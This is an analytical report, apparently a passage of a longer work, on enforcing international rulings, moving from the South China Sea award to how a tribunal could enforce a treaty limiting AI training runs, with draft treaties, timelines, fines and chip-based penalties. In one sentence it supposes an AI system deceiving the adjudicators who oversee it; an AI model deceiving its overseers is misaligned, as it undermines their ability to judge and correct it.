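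A defendant that boycotts a case does not always ignore the result. In 2013 Russia refused to take part when the Netherlands sued over the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship that Russia had seized with 30 people on board. The Hamburg tribunal ordered their release in November. Russia freed them within weeks, officially under an amnesty, and later returned the ship and paid 2.7 million euros in a settlement. Russia lost little by releasing the activists, but to comply with the South China Sea ruling, China would have had to give up a military base and a claim it had taught its citizens to regard as their own.

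### The sea after the award

China still has its base on Mischief Reef, and its coast guard still confronts Philippine ships. On 17 June 2024 its crews blocked Philippine navy boats heading to a small garrison at Second Thomas Shoal, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. China's ambassador in Manila called the award "thoroughly illegal" on its tenth anniversary (Chen, 2026, *Beijing renews attacks on landmark South China Sea ruling on 10th anniversary*).

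The Philippines had no sanction it could use to enforce the award. The convention makes an award final and binding but provides no fines or authorised retaliation, and the arbitrators' work ended with the case. China could veto any action by the UN Security Council. It is also the Philippines' largest trading partner, so a trade war would hurt the Philippines far more than China. During the 2012 standoff, China tightened its inspections of Philippine bananas, and fruit rotted in Chinese ports.

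Philippine politics also weakened the award. Rodrigo Duterte became president 12 days before the ruling and set it aside in the hope of Chinese investment. After he visited Beijing that autumn, Chinese ships let some Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal. His approach improved China's conduct at sea for a while, but China had granted the access as a favour and later withdrew it.

### What the award did achieve

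The award legally binds only China and the Philippines, but its reasoning helps every state whose waters the nine-dash line crosses. In 2020 Indonesia cited the award in a diplomatic note to the United Nations that rejected China's claims. Australia did the same, as did Britain, France and Germany in a joint note. The United States, which has never joined the convention, adopted the main findings as its own position that July. Before the 2016 award, these governments could object to China's claims only on their own reading of the convention, which China could more easily dismiss as the opinion of a rival.

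The award also gave the Philippines' allies a clearer reason to help. Gomez (2026), in *Philippines commemorates 2016 South China Sea ruling rejected by Beijing*, reports that the Biden and Trump administrations have both called on China to comply and warned that the United States must defend Filipino forces if they come under armed attack. That duty comes from a 1951 defence treaty and does not depend on the award. Robles (2026), in *Against the odds*, reports that Philippine officials and analysts believe their deterrence can now make China "at least hesitate", a confidence based mainly on ships, missiles and alliances.

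CNA's *The Philippines marks ten years since an arbitration ruling* (2026) points out that the ruling has done little to bring the rival claimants to an agreement. But it remained valid while Duterte ignored it, so his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., could take it up again in 2022 without a new case or China's consent. In 2024 the Philippines wrote its maritime zones into national law based on the ruling.

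## What a court or arbitral tribunal could do for an international AI agency

No treaty has yet created an international AI agency, but researchers have drafted several that would. They have explained in detail how inspectors might detect a violation but have written much less about who would rule on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of detection methods, does not cover enforcement. The drafts that cover enforcement mostly have governments rather than judges rule on violations.

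### Who decides under the existing drafts

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI far more capable than humans would probably destroy humanity. Their treaty would ban using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations to train an AI model. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that many. The United States and China would govern the agreement through a council that other states could join later.

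Article XI covers disputes and borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state that suspects another of a violation notifies both that state and the council. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time that convention allows. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the council can call an inspection, and the state must let the inspectors in within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII, which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres.

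The Chemical Weapons Convention also encourages members to take disputes to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), but the AI draft mentions no court. Its council decides by consensus, even when one of the council's own members is accused. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres, or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Zimbabwe had a similar advantage among southern Africa's heads of state. To compensate, the draft lets both powers use their own intelligence services to check on each other and take Protective Actions without the council's approval.

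*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) starts with the same limit but has a much weaker disputes clause. States in a dispute would have to consult each other and settle it by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. They could choose arbitration, but neither could force the other into it. Members would report suspected dangerous development to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. Members would negotiate the agency itself later.

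Only Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose something close to a court. They want AI systems to respect basic rights such as life and property, and a system of adjudicators to interpret those rights. National courts would hear cases against companies. An international body would take over when a state seemed to be breaking the rules or failing to enforce them. Lower bodies could ask higher ones for guidance, as national judges ask the EU's Court of Justice. The adjudicators could also revise old decisions if they later discovered, with better tools, that an AI system had deceived them. Bajgar and Horenovsky admit that a country might ignore the rules.

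Governments have already signed one treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024. Its disputes clause, which resembles Miotti's, provides for negotiation or any other peaceful means the parties choose, including help from the conference of the parties. The convention also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, and a government could easily say that its most advanced AI projects do so.

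| Text | Who decides | Deadlines | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A US–China council, by consensus | 36 hours, 5 days, 24 hours | Loss of hardware, sanctions, Protective Actions |
| Miotti | The states in dispute | None | Left to the Security Council |
| Bajgar and Horenovsky | National courts, then an international body | None | Mainly penalties under national law |
| Council of Europe convention | The states in dispute | None | None |

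### The EU's own AI law

The European Commission could bring infringement cases over the EU's AI Act. Article 70 required every member state to name the authorities that would enforce the act by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) reports that some states had not formally done so a week before the deadline. The digital rights group epicenter.works published an appeal from 31 organisations asking the Commission to act.

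Machine Herald (2026) reported that in April 2026 a Commission web page still listed no market surveillance authority for 19 of the 27 member states. On the same page, the Commission warned that it "may launch a formal infringement procedure", but it had not announced one over Article 70. It had been stricter about an earlier law on data sharing, sending letters of formal notice to 18 governments that had failed to name a coordinator (Agence Europe, *European Commission reminds 18 Member States*).

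The Commission has much stronger powers over companies. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. A company with sales of 20 billion euros could owe 600 million. It could also lose access to the EU market, which gives it a commercial reason to comply. An AI agency could likewise get further by acting against companies, as long as their home governments did not protect them or back the violation.

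### A hypothetical case: a member refuses an inspection

Suppose a member of an AI agency hosts a data centre with 32,500 H100 chips, the Nvidia model that Scher and colleagues use to measure computing power. A state-backed company there starts a training run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times Scher and colleagues' limit. The agency spots the activity from satellite images and electricity use and asks to send inspectors, but the government refuses. On the first day of the run, the agency sues in its own court, which works at the pace of the EU's Court of Justice.

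If the chips work at 40 percent of their rated speed, the run takes 90 days, which is realistic. The research group Epoch AI wrote in a comment under *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* that recent large runs commonly take up to 90 days. It estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It puts the useful maximum at about nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around 2027.

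The table applies the intervals from Poland's case over the muzzle law to both lengths.

| Step | Days after the lawsuit | 90-day run | Nine-month run (270 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim order | 104 | Ended 14 days earlier | 166 days left |
| Daily fine | 209 | Ended 119 days earlier | 61 days left |
| Final judgment | 795 | Ended 705 days earlier | Ended 525 days earlier |

The court would order the 90-day run to stop two weeks after it had finished. Its order would come before the nine-month run ended, but a fine of one million euros a day would total only about 61 million euros by the time the model was complete. These figures are also optimistic, because the European Commission sued Poland more than a year after the muzzle law took effect.

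The fine is small compared with what the government and company have already spent. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so 32,500 of them would cost about a billion. Renting them for the run, at an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, would cost about 140 million. The largest data centres cost far more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that one drawing a gigawatt of power costs 50 to 60 billion dollars. Over a year, a fine of a million euros a day would add up to less than 1 percent of that.

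Adjusting the fine for national wealth would help only a little. The US economy is about six times the size of Germany's, so the Commission's formula would give at most about 8.3 million euros a day for the United States, or about 750 million euros over 90 days. A government that expects the model to bring it military superiority or rapid economic growth would probably pay.

A smaller violation would be even harder to stop. A run of just over 10^24 operations would take about three days on 10,000 of these chips, so it would finish before Scher and colleagues' five-day deadline for an explanation. The same run would take five years on 16 chips, the most that their treaty allows outside monitored facilities. Controlling where the chips are is therefore more promising than trying to catch each run in time.

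The final judgment could also be out of date. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After 795 days, a developer could train an equally capable model with about an eleventh of the computation, so the judges might correctly enforce a limit that no longer kept out dangerous models.

A court can act faster than this. The EU's Court of Justice provisionally banned logging in the Białowieża forest a week after the Commission asked, by which time the hypothetical run would be only 8 percent complete. Arbitration can be slow to start because the parties usually choose the arbitrators after the dispute begins. The South China Sea panel took about five months to assemble. Under the law of the sea, the standing tribunal in Hamburg can issue urgent orders while the arbitrators are being chosen. It issued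 one in the *Arctic Sunrise* case 32 days after the Dutch request.

The agency could also sue earlier, over the construction of an undeclared data centre. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), the fastest frontier data centre so far was completed in about four months, and the fastest planned one-gigawatt data centre would take 12 months. Even a wait of 104 days, as in the Polish case, would leave just enough time to stop work on the fastest of these before it was finished.

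### What a tribunal could contribute

Judges could establish what happened even if the member kept inspectors out. After mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the ICJ held in 1949 that Britain could rely more on circumstantial evidence because Albania alone controlled the territory. An AI treaty could go further and require judges to presume that a run is above the limit if the host refuses an inspection. Scher and colleagues propose a related presumption, that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, so the agency would not have to prove what the developer intended.

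A tribunal could also decide who was responsible for a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) asks how to tell whether a cloud company or its customer committed one, and whether a government was behind it. Courts regularly answer such questions, but secrecy would be their main difficulty here, because the best evidence might come from spies or intercepted messages that no government wants to show to foreign judges, let alone the accused.

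An order to pause a training run would be easier to justify than many of the EU's interim orders. Developers save their progress during training, so they could resume after a pause, whereas Poland claimed that closing the Turów mine even briefly would destroy a power plant. In the hypothetical case, a 30-day pause would idle chips that would otherwise earn about $47 million, which the agency could repay if it lost the case. If the run continued and produced a dangerous model, no payment could undo the harm.

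Someone inside the country would still have to carry out the order. Miotti's treaty would help by making members prepare and regularly test emergency plans for stopping a run. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose letting an international network of public AI safety institutes pause development that poses unacceptable risks. The order should cover all large-scale use of the data centre, not only the named run. Otherwise, a company could stop that run and keep working on the next one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that developers use much of their computing power on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release.

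A ruling could also make it legally safer for other states to act against a violator. International law lets a state injured by a breach suspend some of its own obligations to the violator, but that state bears the risk of being wrong about the breach. If a tribunal had already found a breach, governments could cut off chip exports to the violator with less fear of breaking the law themselves.

That cover would probably not extend to bombing a data centre. Most international lawyers read the UN Charter as allowing force in self-defence only against an armed attack that has happened or is imminent. A clause in an AI agreement could not change this, because the Charter prevails over other treaties. Scher and colleagues, however, argue that self-defence may require acting before anyone has built superintelligence. Judges asked to approve an air strike might well refuse, which would give governments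 planning one a reason to keep the tribunal out of the treaty.

Reviewing such actions may be the tribunal's most valuable task. Scher and colleagues allow them only if they are necessary and proportionate, and require a public statement of the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping. Judges could check whether an action met these requirements. In the draft, however, the council reviews actions by consensus, so the United States or China could block any finding against itself. A smaller state whose data centre had been destroyed on false evidence would have nowhere else to complain. WTO arbitrators have shown that an outside check can work by allowing Brazil well under a third of the retaliation it requested.

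Finally, a ruling can help people inside the defiant state. Poland's Supreme Court judges relied on an interim order to return to their offices. An AI regulator could cite a ruling when refusing to approve a run, as could engineers refusing to work on one. Scher and colleagues would also make it a violation to punish whistleblowers. A company with property and customers abroad might obey a ruling that its own government rejected, because foreign courts could act against the company. This kind of support depends on independent officials and judges. Turkish courts have refused to carry out the Strasbourg judgments on Osman Kavala, and many governments control their courts and companies more tightly than Türkiye does.

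### What a ruling could not do

A tribunal has no police, so it could not seize the chips. It also could not reverse a completed training run, whereas Poland could reinstate its judges. The tribunal could order the government to delete the model, but a finished model is a file that someone can copy within hours, and inspectors could never be sure they had found every copy.

A member could also leave. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, which would give a court time to hear an urgent case. Finke recommends four months, so that other members could react quickly if a state outside the agreement began to catch up. With four months' notice, a court moving at the pace of the Polish case would issue its interim order about two weeks before the member could leave. Finke's notice period is shorter than most of those in the 86 agreements covered by an earlier study, so a tribunal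 would need a faster procedure to match it.

Scher and colleagues propose requiring a state to hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it leaves, but they found no close precedent. A state leaving to build forbidden AI would be the least likely to comply. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Many states never recognised its exit, but it tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

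The members could disable the court too. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the council's members provide the agency's budget, so if the agency had a court, either power could cut off the court's funding. The treaty could protect the judges with a budget fixed for several years, appointment by majority vote, and terms that continue until a successor takes office. Such rules would stop one government from blocking appointments, as the United States has done at the WTO, but they would not stop a large group of members from closing the court.

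### Substitutes for the EU's budget

The EU can collect fines because it owes its members money. An AI agency would probably owe its members little, so it would need to hold something else they valued.

Members could pay a deposit when they joined, and the agency could deduct fines from it without their consent. A deposit of a billion euros would cover 1,000 days of fines at a million euros a day. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar idea, in which the United States would place assets with a third party and lose them if it used powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. None of these drafts proposes deposits to cover an agency's fines, but the idea could easily be extended to them.

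Patell and Guest see three difficulties. The first is that if the United States got its assets back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and break its promise the next day. A membership deposit would partly avoid this if the agency kept it while the state remained a member. The second difficulty, the amount, is harder to solve. A sum large enough to deter a government may be more than it would ever agree to hand over, and powerful AI could make its economy so rich that the loss hardly mattered. Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of Russia's reserves in 2022, and Russia went on fighting in Ukraine for years. The third difficulty is that a state with powerful AI might take the deposit back by force.

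Chips would make a better deposit than cash. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. It could use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise, so they could stay there indefinitely. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy them. A tribunal could also use such chips for graduated penalties, by ordering the host to cut off a tenth of the member's access each week and restore it once the member let inspectors in. This is an inference from their proposal. The arrangement would give the host country considerable power, and a member planning a forbidden run would do it on the chips it had kept at home.

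Remote control over the chips would solve that problem. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests enforcing limits by revoking the licences that chips need to operate, or by making the chips deactivate themselves. Scher and colleagues mention a licensing system that requires several states' approval, and switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but they leave both out of their main text. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the hardware for one such system could take several years to develop. Finke assumes that states will not have such remote control, and concludes that a great power would then comply mainly to protect its reputation.

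If such licences existed and let chips operate until a tribunal ordered them to stop, a member could protect its run by delaying the case or blocking the appointment of judges. If the licences instead expired every month unless the tribunal renewed them, the same tactics would shut down the member's own data centre. This arrangement, also an inference, would give members a reason to keep the tribunal working. But a hacked system or a paralysed tribunal could then halt hospitals and businesses that had done nothing wrong, so governments would be slow to accept it.

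The agency could also withhold shared benefits. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons both help their members with peaceful uses of the technology. The chemical weapons body suspended some of Syria's rights after Syria used such weapons. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Losing access to imported chips or foreign models would hurt most countries badly. It would matter much less to the United States or China, which have the most to share and depend least on other countries.

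### Judges or a political council

A council of governments has advantages over a court, especially in an emergency. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that if members can detect a violation almost at once, they may have to complete their response within hours. No court can hear both sides that quickly. Council members also control the intelligence, sanctions and armed forces that a response would need. They can also bargain, for example by offering a state security guarantees if it stops its run, while judges can only decide whether the run is legal.

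Great powers are also more likely to accept a council than a court. When the ICJ agreed in 1984 to hear Nicaragua's case over American support for rebels there, the United States withdrew from the case and later ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. After losing in 1986, it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Governments avoided this problem in the nuclear field by giving the decisions to political bodies. As Wasil and colleagues explain, the nuclear agency's inspectors report to a board of 35 states, which can refer a violation to the Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions.

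In practice, though, councils are often slow. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in August 2002, but the agency's board did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006, a delay of about three and a half years and far longer than the Polish case took. A council that needs consensus can also stop working. The United States and Russia set up a joint commission to resolve disputes under their New START nuclear treaty, but Wasil and colleagues report that Russia had not attended a session since October 2021.

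The better design would probably use both a council and a tribunal. The council could order a pause at once, but the order would lapse after two or three weeks unless the tribunal confirmed it. Scher and colleagues use a similar rule for their limits, which the head of the technical body can change in an emergency for thirty days without the council's approval. The tribunal would decide whether the member had broken the treaty, and no government could veto its finding. The council would then choose the sanction. To stop the accused member from blocking the sanction, the treaty could borrow the WTO's rule that a decision takes effect unless every member opposes it.

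The United States and China would have to agree to this, and they would give up the most. Each might still prefer a tribunal to relying on the other's word, since a false accusation could lead to an attack on its data centres. Even if they insisted on exempting themselves, the tribunal could hear cases against every other member and review the sanctions those members imposed on each other.
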